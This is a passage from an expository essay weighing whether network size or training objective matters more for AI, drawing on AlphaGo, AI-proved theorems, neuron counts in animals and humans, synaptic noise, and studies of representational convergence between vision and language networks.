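plus a penalty on large weights. Here z is the result of the game and v is the network's forecast of it. The second term is the ordinary imitation loss, with the search as the demonstrator. When the network improves, the search it guides improves too, so the network always has a stronger player to copy. A later and larger version had a rating of 3,055 when it played its network's favourite move and 5,185 with search.

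The fourth step of the critique therefore needs a qualification. Learning to match outputs limits a network to a fixed level only if the demonstrator it copies never improves. The rules of Go provide endless reliable results to improve against, but most human activities don't.

### Theorems that nobody had proved

By late 2026, AI models had proved major open theorems, including the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can solve approximately. Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

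There was no existing proof to store in a table, and a vote among mathematicians would not have produced one. These results refute any forecast that systems built on next-word prediction could not do original research. Skalse asked in 2023 whether a system that began by predicting papers could go on to make discoveries, and they show that it can, at least in mathematics.

They do not show that copying was enough, because developers also train such models by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for correct results. In mathematics a program can often check an answer or a formal proof, so the reward depends on whether the method worked, not on whether it resembles a human's. The first AlphaGo was trained in the same order, with the network learning from people and then training to win. A critic can fairly say that reinforcement learning pushed the models towards good methods in a way that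 copying does not.

A defender of pretraining can reply that reinforcement learning needs a model that sometimes succeeds. A model producing random tokens would hit on a particular ten-token answer about once in 10⁴⁷ attempts, so it would almost never receive a reward. AlphaGo Zero could start from random play because every game of Go has a winner, so even two hopeless players generate something to learn from, whereas a hopeless attempt at a proof fails and earns no reward. Copying human text probably gave the mathematical models their starting point. If so, a larger network would start from a better one because it copies better.

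The proofs also cannot be attributed to size alone. Measuring its contribution would require testing base models of several sizes, each with and without the same reinforcement learning. If the larger models gained more from the reinforcement learning, size and the change of objective would be working together, and neither could replace the other.

The critique still mostly applies to work that is hard to check. The crowdworkers who compared answers with ChatGPT's often rewarded confidence over accuracy, and training a model on their ratings would have strengthened the same tendency in the model. Developers still depend heavily on human examples and approval for tasks like legal advice or long-range forecasts, where the right answer may take years to emerge or never does.

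## The argument from brain size

Many people who think size matters most in artificial networks point to the brain. They argue that evolution made humans intelligent mainly by enlarging a brain that already existed, and that engineers can do the same with networks.

1. Across species, intelligence rises with the number of neurons.
2. The human brain is an ordinary primate brain with more neurons.
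3. The brain learns in much the same way throughout, so the extra neurons added more of the same machinery.
4. Artificial networks resemble brains closely enough for the lesson to carry over.
5. So what artificial networks chiefly need is size.

Astral Codex Ten's *Why Should Intelligence Be Related To Neuron Count?* gives a popular version of the argument, covering animals, people and AI. The essay notes that more storage would explain why a larger brain holds more facts, but not why it solves an unfamiliar visual puzzle in under a minute. Its best guess is that a small brain has to represent several concepts with the same neurons, so the concepts interfere with one another. Overlapping directions in a narrow Transformer cause the same kind of interference.

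### Counting neurons

Brain weight is a poor guide to ability. Cows and chimpanzees both have brains of about 400 grams, and an elephant's is three times as heavy as a human's. The ratio of brain weight to body weight is no better a guide, since capuchin monkeys have a higher ratio than gorillas but do worse on tests of cognition.

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel counts cells instead. Her laboratory breaks brain tissue down into a soup of loose cell nuclei and counts the nuclei in samples of it. Her chapter in *In the Light of Evolution* (2013) puts the average human brain at 86 billion neurons. It also explains why a brain's weight is a misleading guide to its number of neurons. In rodents, neurons get bigger as brains do, so a brain with ten times as many neurons is about 35 times as heavy, compared with only 10 or 11 times in primates. A rodent with a human-sized brain would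 have about 12 billion neurons.

| Animal | Brain weight | Neurons in the whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| African elephant | 4.6 kg | 257 billion |
| Human | 1.5 kg | 86 billion |
| Chimpanzee | 400 g | 28 billion (predicted) |
| Squirrel monkey | 30 g | 3.2 billion |
| Blue-and-yellow macaw | 21 g | 3.1 billion |
| Owl monkey | 16 g | 1.5 billion |
| Grey parrot | 9 g | 1.6 billion |

In 2013 Herculano-Houzel predicted that humans would have more neurons than any other animal. But *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reported that an adult male elephant had three times as many as a human. However, 97.5% of the elephant's neurons were in the cerebellum, a densely packed structure at the back of the brain that helps to control movement, among other things. Its cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer most closely associated with thought, weighed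 twice as much as a human's but had only 5.6 billion neurons, compared with 16.3 billion in a human's.

The group had previously proposed that ability follows the total number of neurons in the cortex and cerebellum. After studying the elephant, they favoured the number in the cortex alone. That may well be right, but they chose this measure after seeing that it ranked humans first, and humans may not rank first even by this measure. In 2014 Heidi Mortensen and colleagues estimated that the long-finned pilot whale has 37 billion cortical neurons, more than twice the human figure. Herculano-Houzel had expected a large whale to have only about 21 billion neurons in its entire brain. However, Mortensen's team sampled thin slices instead of dissolving the tissue, and the two methods may not agree.

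### Clever birds

Birds offer a better test because their brains have a different layout. Most of a mammal's cortex has six layers, while the corresponding part of a bird's brain, the pallium, consists mostly of clusters of neurons. *Different ways of evolving tool-using brains in teleosts and amniotes* (2024) reports that parrots and songbirds have on average twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same weight. Some parrots and songbirds also use tools. *Recent developments in parrot cognition* (2022) reports that, among birds in general, species with more neurons in the pallium invent new behaviours more often.

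AI Impacts' *Investigation into the relationship between neuron count and intelligence* (2019) compared the last four animals in the table. About 80 people read anonymised accounts of how each animal behaves in the wild and rated how complex its thinking seemed. The squirrel monkey and the macaw, which have twice as many neurons as the other two, were rated higher overall, and raters did not consistently place monkeys above birds.

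Nearly all of that gap came from tool use, where the larger-brained animals scored over 3.5 points higher on a ten-point scale. The researchers found no reports of wild owl monkeys or grey parrots using tools, so they counted the behaviour as absent, though grey parrots do use tools in captivity. The comparison also matched the animals on total neurons. Parrots have a much larger share of their neurons in the pallium than monkeys have in the cortex, so if cortical neurons are what matters, the birds should have scored higher.

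Ravens fit the rule less well. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (2020) reports that young ravens did about as well as chimpanzees and orangutans on most tests in a set designed for primates, though not on the spatial ones. A raven has roughly 2 billion neurons, less than a tenth of the chimpanzee's predicted 28 billion. Either the tests missed much of what apes can do, or ravens do far more with each neuron.

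The bird evidence therefore supports part of the argument. Intelligence does not depend on one particular arrangement of layers, and within a group of related species, those with more neurons usually have more ability. But species from different groups can have the same number of neurons and quite different levels of ability. Artificial networks follow a similar pattern, since each architecture improves with size along its own curve.

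### Bigger brains among humans

Among people, brain size and test scores are weakly correlated. Gideon Nave and colleagues (2019) used scans of 13,608 people in the UK Biobank, a large health database, and found a correlation of 0.19 between brain volume and scores on a short reasoning test. Simon Cox and colleagues (2019) used the same database and found a correlation of 0.28 with a combined measure from four tests. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in scores that goes with brain volume, about 4% and 8%. On an IQ scale, people whose brains are one standard deviation larger than average would score about 3 or 4 points higher.

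Family background does not explain all of the link between brain size and test scores. James Lee and colleagues (2019) found that the sibling with the larger brain also tends to score higher. But volume is only a stand-in for the number of neurons. Counting neurons means dissolving the brain, and Astral Codex Ten knew of nobody who had checked whether people with higher scores have more of them. A comparison of men and women suggests that the number of neurons is far from the only thing that matters. Bente Pakkenberg and Hans Jørgen Gundersen estimated in 1997 that men have 23 billion cortical neurons and women 19 billion, yet men and women get about the same average scores on general intelligence tests.

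In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Branwen calls the effect of brain volume surprisingly small. A small effect is compatible with size being important, because human brains differ by only about 10% from one person to the next. In Chinchilla's formula, 10% more parameters reduces the part of the loss due to limited size by just 3%. Differences that small would be hard to see among the other things that affect a test score, even if a thousandfold increase in size mattered enormously.

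### A scaled-up primate brain

Herculano-Houzel's main claim about humans is that their brains follow the same rules as other primates' brains. A human brain has about as many neurons as one would expect in a primate brain of its weight, and its ratio of neurons to other cells, about one to one, is also as expected. The human cortex makes up 82% of the brain's mass but has only about a fifth of its neurons, a share typical of mammals. She suggests that humans may owe their abilities simply to having so many neurons.

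Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that a cell count would give the same result whether or not the brain's fine wiring had changed, because it measures only how many neurons a brain has and how much energy they use. Two computer programs can take up the same memory and use the same power even though one plays chess and the other prints random numbers.

The usual reply is that the human brain grew too quickly for evolution to redesign it. Herculano-Houzel and Jon Kaas estimated from skull sizes that *Australopithecus* and its close relatives had 27 to 35 billion neurons, *Homo erectus* 62 billion, and Neanderthals and their immediate predecessors 76 to 90 billion. The increase took perhaps three million years. Jeff Hawkins argues that this was too short for evolution to do much more than copy a unit it already had, the cortical column. *The case for DUF1220 domain dosage* (2014) proposes a genetic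 mechanism of this kind, in which extra copies of one short stretch of DNA led to more neurons.

This makes a completely new learning algorithm unlikely. It doesn't rule out smaller changes with large effects, and there is at least one candidate. A human-only copy of the gene SRGAP2 appeared between two and three million years ago, in the middle of the expansion. When researchers put it into mice in 2012, the animals' neurons grew more connection points, which also took longer to mature. Counting neurons would not detect this change in wiring.

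Growth also directly changes a brain's wiring. In primates, the number of cortical neurons with long-distance connections grows as the 0.84th power of the total number of cortical neurons. Tripling the total therefore cuts the proportion with such connections by about 16%, so a larger brain does relatively more of its work locally. This is quite different from widening every layer of an artificial network while keeping it fully connected.

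A larger brain also had to be worth the energy it used. Each billion neurons uses about 6 kilocalories a day, so the human brain needs 516, a quarter of the energy the body uses. Herculano-Houzel argues that great apes on a raw diet could not eat enough to support so many neurons, and that cooking removed this limit. If so, other apes may have lacked the food for a larger brain, and their smaller brains are not evidence that more neurons would not have helped them.

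### What evolution supplies besides neurons

Decent evidence suggests that much of the brain learns in a similar way. Regions of the cortex look broadly alike and can change function. When blind people read Braille, areas that normally process vision respond to touch. When researchers rerouted the nerves from newborn ferrets' eyes to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing, that part learned to respond to what the animals saw.

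But a learner also needs an objective. Adam Marblestone, Greg Wayne and Konrad Kording argued in 2016 that the brain trains on many objectives, which differ between regions and change as a child grows, within a structure that evolution has prepared. One of their examples is how babies learn to recognise hands, which are small, variable and hard to pick out in a scene. A simple built-in rule could flag any moving thing that touches an object and sets it moving. That thing is usually a hand, so the baby would get labelled examples without a teacher.

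Anthony Zador (2019) puts more weight on the circuits an animal is born with. A foal walks within hours, far too soon to have learned how by trial and error. Zador also points out that the human genome is too small to list every connection in the brain. Naming the target of one connection among 86 billion neurons takes about 36 bits, so a full list for 100 trillion connections would need 3.6 × 10¹⁵ bits. The genome has about 6 × 10⁹ bits, some 600,000 times too few, so it must contain compact rules for growing a brain instead of a plan of the finished one.

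This gives some support to the case for size, because it means that learning has to fill in most of the detail. But an inductive bias consists of compact rules, and evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to select good ones.

Steven Byrnes, who researches brain-like AI, accepts that the cortex runs something like a single learning algorithm. He divides the brain into a large part that learns from scratch, about 96% of its volume, and a small part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, that "steers" the large one. The steering part makes sugar pleasant, pain unpleasant and other people interesting. Herculano-Houzel counted about 0.7 billion neurons outside the human cortex and cerebellum, under 1% of the total, and the steering circuits contain only some of these. A theory of intelligence based on the number of neurons could therefore match the data while leaving out nearly everything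 that sets the brain's objectives.

The brain is poor evidence that size helps whatever the objective, because its size worked together with objectives that evolution had already tuned. A defender of the argument can fairly answer that developers also supply an objective, and that human text already contains much of what people gained from evolution and culture. That is a reason to expect large language models to do well, but it is a different argument that depends on the text.

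### Noisy synapses

Neurons connect at synapses, whose strengths play roughly the role of a network's weights. Unlike weights stored in a computer, synapses keep changing after learning. Raman and O'Leary note in *Optimal plasticity for memory maintenance during ongoing synaptic change* that connections in many brain circuits are substantially remodelled over hours to days, and that most of this change occurs even when the animal is learning nothing.

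Raman, Perez Rotondo and O'Leary (2019), in *Fundamental bounds on learning performance in neural circuits*, worked out how synaptic noise changes the benefit of size. In their simulations, a fixed "teacher" network defined a task, and "student" networks of different sizes learned to reproduce its outputs from imperfect feedback. Even the smallest student was large enough to do the task perfectly, and all of them started with the same error. Without synaptic noise, the larger students still learned faster and ended with less error. With a little noise in every synapse, performance improved with size up to a point and then got worse.

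The mathematics, which Raman and O’Leary (2018) set out in an earlier version, divides the change in the synapses between two rounds of feedback into three parts. The squared size of the average change is

γ₁² + γ₂² + γ₃² × N/T

where N is the number of synapses and T is the time between rounds. γ₁ is useful movement towards lower error. γ₂ is movement in wrong directions, caused by faulty feedback or by other things the brain is learning at the time. γ₃ is the random drift of each individual synapse.

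Adding spare synapses helps with γ₂. The total size of γ₂ is fixed, so each synapse moves less in a larger network. The error also becomes less sensitive to random changes in the synapses, because there are many ways to get the right output. But every new synapse adds its own drift, so the last term grows with N.

When γ₁ is small, the best size comes out at about

N = T × (γ₂/γ₃)²

which is where the drift has grown as large as the other errors. With values from one of the simulations (T = 1, γ₂ = 1.5 and γ₃ = 0.05), that is about 900 synapses. Reducing γ₃ to 0.03 raises it to 2,500. A worse learning rule also raises the best size, since there is more error for the spare synapses to dilute. Simulated networks with these settings agreed with the predictions.

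The limit applies to a given task, so a large brain could avoid it by using different circuits for different tasks. Noise may also not be purely harmful. *Noise in Neurons and Synapses Enables Reliable Associative Memory Storage* (Zhang, Zhang and Stepanyants, 2021) argues that it can help model circuits store memories reliably.

The limit doesn't apply to artificial networks, because their weights change only when training changes them. The other half of the result, that extra parameters can speed up learning even when a smaller network could do the task, still applies. But the result also weakens the comparison with brains. If some of the brain's synapses are there to make up for unreliable feedback, a network with exact gradients may not need as many connections.

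### From synapses to parameters

The usual estimate for the human brain is 100 trillion synapses, or a little over 1,000 per neuron. This estimate is loose because cortical neurons may have from 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each, which gives 16 to 160 trillion for the cortex alone. Most neurons in the cerebellum are tiny granule cells that receive only about four or five inputs.

Counting each synapse as one parameter is a further guess. Synapses seem to have a limited number of distinct strengths. Thomas Bartol and colleagues estimated in 2015, from the sizes of synapses in a rat's brain, that each can hold about 4.7 bits, not far from the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured in language models. Barrett and van Rossum calculated in *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses* (2008) that synapses with only a few strengths can store about as much as ones whose strength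 varies continuously, as long as each neuron doesn't have too many synapses.

A biological neuron does more processing than a unit in an artificial network. David Beniaguev and colleagues (2021) needed an artificial network of five to eight layers to imitate a single cortical neuron accurately. If that extra processing is useful, the brain is comparable to a larger artificial network than its synapse count suggests.

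Branwen notes that GPT-3 has well under 1% as many parameters as the brain has synapses, and that some neuroscientists would count each synapse as thousands of parameters. By that count, GPT-3 is less than a hundred-thousandth the size of a brain, yet it seems to know and do far more than that fraction would suggest. People who lose half their brain in early childhood can also develop surprisingly well. He concludes that either artificial networks use their parameters much more efficiently than the brain does, or the brain has far more parameters than it needs to store a person's knowledge.

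If a parameter contributes about as much as a synapse, today's models perform better than their size would predict. If it does not, nobody knows how large a network would have to be to match a brain. Anyone defending step four of the argument has to address this dilemma. Similarities between the activity of brains and artificial networks are also relevant, but they concern what each has learned, and do not show how many parameters are equivalent to a synapse.

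### 100 trillion synapses and 200 million tokens

In November 2026, Vegesna and colleagues at the company Q Labs drew the boldest conclusion from these numbers, that current networks are 10 million times too small. A person has about 100 trillion synapses and learns from about 200 million tokens of language, or one token for every 500,000 synapses. Chinchilla's rule uses 20 tokens per parameter, which is 10 million times as many. For 30 trillion tokens, that rule gives a network of 1.5 trillion parameters, while the human ratio gives 15 quintillion (1.5 × 10¹⁹).

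The comparison counts every synapse, including those used for seeing, walking and digesting, but only the data that arrives as words. Children also take in data by watching, listening, touching things and moving about. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has estimated that about 10¹⁵ bytes reach a child's brain through the eyes in the first four years. Counting that data gives about 10 bytes per synapse, which almost eliminates the gap.

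Branwen rejects that kind of estimate because most of what the senses deliver is repetitive. Someone looking at a screen receives a huge number of bits but very little new information. He points out that an image can be represented by a few hundred or a few thousand tokens, and that fairly small models learn to handle them. He adds that people who are blind or deaf often have normal fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems), which would be impossible if the volume of sensory data were critical.

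His point about redundancy is good. The point about blindness is weaker, because a blind child still hears, touches, moves and senses what happens as a result. It shows that no single sense is essential, but it doesn't show that words would be enough.

Redundancy can also be roughly estimated. Suppose a person takes in one new scene worth 1,000 tokens every minute, or every second, for 16 hours a day until age 20.

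| What counts as data | Amount | Gap from Chinchilla's ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 200 million tokens | 10 million |
| One new scene a minute | 7 billion tokens | 280,000 |
| One new scene a second | 420 billion tokens | 5,000 |
| Everything reaching the eyes by age four | 10¹⁵ bytes | 2 |

Even in the third row, the brain has thousands of times more synapses than Chinchilla's rule would give for its data, so Q Labs is probably right that the brain is large for the amount of data it learns from. But the exact factor of 10 million is close to meaningless, because it depends almost entirely on what one counts.

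This also falls well short of showing that networks should copy the ratio. A longer childhood would give an animal more data but has disadvantages of its own, so extra synapses may have been an easier way for brains to improve. Some of those synapses may compensate for noise. People might also learn from so few words because of their inherited objectives and circuits, in which case a network with the same ratio but none of those advantages would overfit. Q Labs' own experiments support the milder claim that when text is scarce, more parameters help if training regularises them heavily and spreads them over an ensemble.

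### Could extreme size explain how people generalise?

*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* offers a reason why a brain might need so much spare capacity. Language models can memorise a page after seeing it once but make odd mistakes on problems people find easy, while people forget almost every page they read but often grasp the general idea. Branwen suggests that these facts are connected because a network of ordinary size gets stuck in a nearby solution made of memorised cases and shortcuts. A vastly larger network has more routes from that solution to a simpler, more general one, and very large training steps could "catapult" it along them.

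He draws on an effect called grokking. A small network learning a simple kind of arithmetic first memorises all its training examples and fails on every new one. Long after its training error has reached zero, it sometimes begins to get new examples right, because it has moved to a solution that does the arithmetic. Strong weight decay makes this more likely.

The argument also relies on a theorem that Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved in 2021. A network needs roughly n parameters to fit n noisy examples, but about n × d to fit them *smoothly*, where d is the number of independent ways in which the examples vary. If the fit isn't smooth, a tiny change in the input can change the network's answer, which may be why slightly altering a few pixels can fool image classifiers. Branwen infers from the paper's estimates that ImageNet models are at least a hundred times too small, and guesses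 that a language model might need 100 trillion parameters. However, the theorem shows only that a smooth fit requires about n × d parameters, and a network with that many can still fit the examples without being smooth.

The proposal offers one explanation for many puzzles, including why childhood lasts so long and why adults remember so little of it. That breadth is also a reason for caution, because a vague enough idea can fit almost anything. Nobody has trained a language model of this size in this way. Branwen expects early attempts to look like failures until late in training, which would make it hard to tell whether the idea is wrong or the run is just unfinished.

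He describes a test that small laboratories could afford. They would train networks of several sizes, both by the ordinary method and by catapulting, and compare the scaling exponents on only the hardest 0.1% of arithmetic problems. If catapulting works, its networks should improve faster with scale, even if they start out worse, and their weights should contain a proper procedure for arithmetic. Faster improvement would be evidence that size can help artificial networks in a way that it may have helped brains. But it would come from size combined with a different training method, and the comparison with ordinary networks of the same sizes would show how much the method contributed.

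## Whether large networks converge whatever they are trained on

Brains and artificial networks can respond to the same pictures in similar ways, even though they learn very differently. Some researchers claim more broadly that all good enough networks come to represent the world in the same way. If so, the choice of objective would matter less, because a large network would learn much the same representation whatever it was trained to do.

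*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known statement of this idea. A network's **representation** of a picture or sentence is the list of numbers that one of its layers computes for it. The paper proposes that networks trained with different objectives and on different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners who know the world only by its shadows on a cave wall. In this analogy, photographs and captions are two sets of shadows, and a good enough learner could work out the same world from either.

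### Three reasons to expect convergence

Huh and colleagues suggest three causes of convergence. The first is that training on more tasks leaves fewer possible representations. Many are good enough to tell cats from trucks, but fewer also support counting objects and judging distance. The second is that a larger network is more likely to be able to express the best representation, if one exists, while two small networks may settle on different approximations. The third is that training favours simple solutions. They suggest this bias gets stronger with size, which leaves large networks fewer ways to differ.

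None of these arguments covers every objective. The capacity argument works only if different objectives have similar best solutions, so it nearly assumes its conclusion. The argument from shared tasks applies only to networks that learn to do many things. Huh and colleagues accept that a system for predicting protein structures may have little in common with one that keeps a car in its lane.

They also prove convergence in an idealised world, for contrastive objectives that teach a network to tell things that occur together from things paired at random. The best solution gives a and b a similarity of

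ln [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ]

plus a constant. If umbrellas appear in 2% of scenes, rain in 5% and both in 1%, this is ln 10, or 2.3. A network gets the same number from photographs as from captions, provided that each scene has exactly one of each and neither leaves anything out. Real captions leave out a great deal, and no photograph can show that somebody believes in freedom of speech.

### Counting shared neighbours

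Two networks' lists of numbers may differ in length and order, so researchers can't compare them entry by entry, but they can compare which inputs each network places close together. For each input, they find the k nearest neighbours in each network and calculate the fraction of neighbours that the two sets share. Suppose a vision network sees five photographs, a language model reads their captions, and k is 2.

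| Photograph | Nearest two, vision | Nearest two, language | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky | wolf, poodle | poodle, wolf | 2 |
| Wolf | husky, poodle | husky, sheep | 1 |
| Poodle | sheep, husky | husky, wolf | 1 |
| Sheep | poodle, husky | wolf, poodle | 1 |
| Taxi | sheep, poodle | poodle, husky | 1 |

The networks share 6 of 10 neighbours, a score of 0.6. This is only slightly above the 0.5 that random choices would score on average, which is k/(n − 1), where k is the number of neighbours chosen for each photograph and n is the number of photographs. The taxi's neighbours are also weak evidence that the networks agree, because neither network had another vehicle to choose.

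Huh and colleagues used 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia and set k to 10. They compared every layer of one network with every layer of the other and kept the highest score. Better language models and better vision networks both agreed more with networks of the other kind. The highest score for any pair was about 0.16, meaning the two networks shared about 1.6 of their ten neighbours on average. Chance would give 0.01. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 counts as strong agreement.

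"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" also compared 78 vision networks with one another and found that those able to solve more of 19 tasks were more alike. But 60 of the 78 were convolutional networks of two standard sizes, trained with contrastive objectives on different image collections, so the result is mostly evidence about data and only weak evidence about size or objective. The paper's comparison with language models is more relevant. CLIP, which learns from captions, agreed with them most, but training it further to classify photographs reduced the agreement, so the objective still made a difference.

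### Larger networks score higher by chance

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger, Wen and Brbić showed that some similarity scores rise with network size even when two networks have nothing in common. They were especially concerned with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares each network's table of similarities between all pairs of inputs.

Wider networks can have a higher CKA by chance. If researchers shuffle the captions so that each photograph has the wrong one, the expected CKA is √(P × Q)/(n − 1), where n is the number of photographs and P and Q are roughly the numbers of independent directions that the two representations use. With 1,024 photographs and 100 directions in each representation, the expected CKA is about 0.10. If one network uses 400 directions instead, it doubles to about 0.20. Depth also raises the score when researchers keep only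 the best-matching pair of layers, because deeper networks have more pairs to choose from. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs, while two 48-layer networks have 2,304.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by repeating the whole calculation many times with shuffled captions. They took a high percentile of the shuffled scores as a threshold τ and rescaled the real score s to (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s was below τ. Suppose a small pair of networks scores 0.30 with a threshold of 0.20, and a large pair scores 0.40 with a threshold of 0.35. The corrected scores are 0.125 for the small pair and 0.077 for the large pair, so the apparent increase with size becomes a decrease.

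Across 204 pairs of vision and language networks, the correction cut the correlation between CKA and language ability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation between neighbour overlap and language ability stayed near 0.85, as expected, because chance overlap depends on k and n but not on width. The researchers concluded that networks converge on which things are close together, but not on the distances between them.

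*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) questions the correction, pointing out that the layer with the highest chance score sets the threshold, even if the real agreement is in another layer. This table shows how consistently CKA rises with the size of the language model, averaged over 17 vision networks. A value of 1 means that every larger model scores higher than the one before, and −1 means that every larger model scores lower.

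| Language models | Parameters | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56 to 7.1 billion | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7 to 30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3 to 13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.07 to 6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When Shi and colleagues compared one fixed layer instead of the best pair, the correction did not reverse the trend in any of the four families. They regard convergence in the full set of distances as an open question. Two of the families have only three sizes each, too few to establish a trend.

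Neighbour overlap isn't entirely reliable either. Huh and colleagues clipped unusually large values before comparing networks. When Shi and colleagues skipped this step for the middle layers of BLOOMZ, the trend in neighbour overlap with model size changed from 0.84 to −0.92. Chance alone doesn't explain why neighbour overlap rises with size, but in at least one model family, whether it rises or falls depends on whether the large values are clipped.

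### Coarse agreement and fine agreement

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) tested whether networks still agree on which items are most similar when the dataset is large enough to contain close matches. With only 1,024 photographs, a car's nearest neighbour may be any other vehicle. With a million, it can be a car in the same pose for a vision network and a caption about the same make for a language model. For one vision network and one language model, the overlap between their ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 with 1,024 images to 0.008 with 15 million. Pairs of vision networks and pairs of language models kept scores of 0.35 to 0.62 in the same test.

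The score did not fall when k, the number of neighbours compared, was kept at 1% of the collection's size. Shi and colleagues reply that the collapse therefore at least partly reflects a change of scale, because ten neighbours among millions are a much narrower group than ten among a thousand. Both results fit the view that vision and language networks agree on broad categories but arrange the details differently. The two groups of researchers disagree mainly about how much agreement "convergence" requires.

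With a million images and k = 10, better language models also no longer agreed noticeably more with vision networks. Koepke and colleagues then tested 55 language models, including recent ones, on the original 1,024 images. On four tests of knowledge and reasoning, newer models fell below the trend that earlier models had followed. The trend partly continued on measures closer to word prediction. The researchers kept the vision networks fixed, which may have limited the agreement scores.

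In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) looked for agreement beyond immediate neighbours. For each network, they linked all the images with the shortest possible set of connections, and counted the links that two networks shared. This score also rose with network size. They then gave less weight to a shared link if its length differed between the two networks. At the second most tolerant of their five settings, a 10% difference in length reduces a link's weight to 0.39, and at the next, stricter setting it reduces the weight almost to zero. Under stricter settings the scores were unsurprisingly lower, but they also rose less with size.

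However, their measure may not capture much more than the original one. The shortest set of connections always includes the link from each image to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88% of the shared connections.

Defenders of the convergence claim regard all this as refining it. For example, the 2026 paper *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, though it says there is no consensus on what networks are converging to.

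### Two objectives on the same data

Most of these comparisons use already trained networks that differ in data, design and objective at once. Shi and colleagues also ran a controlled test of the objective, comparing InfoNCE, a common contrastive loss like the one used for the robots that learned to reach goals, with a related "spectral" loss.

In a small mathematical model of the data, both objectives provably lead to the same ordering of distances but not to the same distances. If InfoNCE gives a squared distance D, the spectral loss gives 2(1 − e^(−D/2t)), where t is a constant. With t = 0.5, squared distances of 1 and 2 become 1.26 and 1.73, so the farther point is still farther, but by less. Two learners, one trained on each objective, would therefore agree perfectly on neighbours if they had unlimited data, but their CKA would stay below 1. Even for eight test inputs, the two learners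 almost never agreed on the full ordering with 270 million training examples, though they nearly always did with 17 billion.

Real image networks did not behave this way. After training on 500,000 images, all 64 pairs of networks trained with different losses failed the test for agreement on neighbours. The two training objectives are much more alike than classifying particle jets and generating them, for example. The experiment did not vary network size, so larger networks might agree more. But the result does not support the idea that objectives stop mattering at ordinary scales.

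### Do larger networks become more like brains?

If networks converge on a description of reality, brains might share that description, and larger networks should then resemble brains more. In *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, Gokce and Schrimpf (2024) trained over 600 vision networks to test this. The networks included residual networks of 18 to 152 layers, Transformers from "tiny" to "large", and versions of one network from a sixteenth to four times its normal width. The training sets ranged from one image per category to more than a million images in total.

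They measured two kinds of agreement. For neural agreement, they fitted a linear formula that predicts recordings from four visual areas of monkeys' brains from a network's activity, then tested it on new images. For behavioural agreement, they checked whether a network confused the same objects as primates did. With C as training compute in units of 10¹³ operations, the fitted scores were

- behaviour: 1 − 1.4 × C^−0.06
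- neural recordings: 0.48 − 0.55 × C^−0.16

| Training compute (operations) | Behaviour | Neural recordings |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| 10¹⁹ | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| 10²² | 0.60 | 0.46 |

Agreement with neural recordings levels off at 0.48, while agreement with behaviour keeps rising. Gokce and Schrimpf's formula for behaviour approaches a perfect score, but so slowly that reaching 0.9 would take about 10³² operations, far outside the range they tested. They saw the same split between behaviour and neural recordings with a self-supervised objective. When only network size grew, the average of all the scores levelled off at about 0.44. They estimate that ten times the compute is best spent on a network twice as large and five times as much data.

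*Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models of inferotemporal visual cortex* (Linsley and colleagues, 2023) reported that as networks became more accurate on ImageNet, they became worse at predicting activity in inferotemporal cortex, the last of the four areas. The networks increasingly relied on visual features that the monkeys' neurons did not respond to. Adding an objective that rewarded networks for using the same image features as people removed this trade-off, which again suggests that the objective matters.

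Results from human brain scans are more favourable to larger networks. Antonello and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI*, used language models with 125 million to 30 billion parameters to predict the brain activity of three people listening to stories. Prediction improved by roughly 2% with each doubling of model size, and by about 15% from the smallest model to the largest. Audio models improved by a comparable amount. *Applicability of scaling laws to vision encoding models* (2023) found that predictions of brain responses to pictures also improved with size, across vision networks of 86 million to 4.3 billion parameters. Those networks were ready-made and had different training data, so size may not account for all of the improvement.

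Predicting brain scans is also a weak test of whether a network resembles the brain. A wider network gives the fitted formula more numbers to use, which can raise the score by itself. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024) reanalysed three older sets of recordings. When the test data came from the same passages as the training data, a simple feature that encoded which moments were close together in time predicted brain activity better than language models did.

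### Similar representations and equal performance

Two networks with identical representations can still differ in how well they perform. Networks can also behave identically when their representations are very different. Suppose one network represents an input as (3, 1), and its last layer multiplies these numbers by 2 and 4 and adds the results, giving 10. A second network represents the same input as (30, 1) and multiplies by 0.2 and 4, which also gives 10. If the second network's first number is always ten times the first network's, the two give the same output for every input.

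They can still differ in which points are nearest neighbours. In the first network, (3, 1) is closer to (2, 1) than to (3, 3). In the second, these points become (30, 1), (20, 1) and (30, 3), and (30, 1) is closer to (30, 3). The two networks have equal losses, so no amount of data can distinguish them. Shi and colleagues confirmed this in a simple linear network, where separate training runs produced different distances and neighbours however much data they used. Weight decay made the runs match by favouring one version over the others. This supports the argument from simplicity, though the simplicity came from the training method and not from size.

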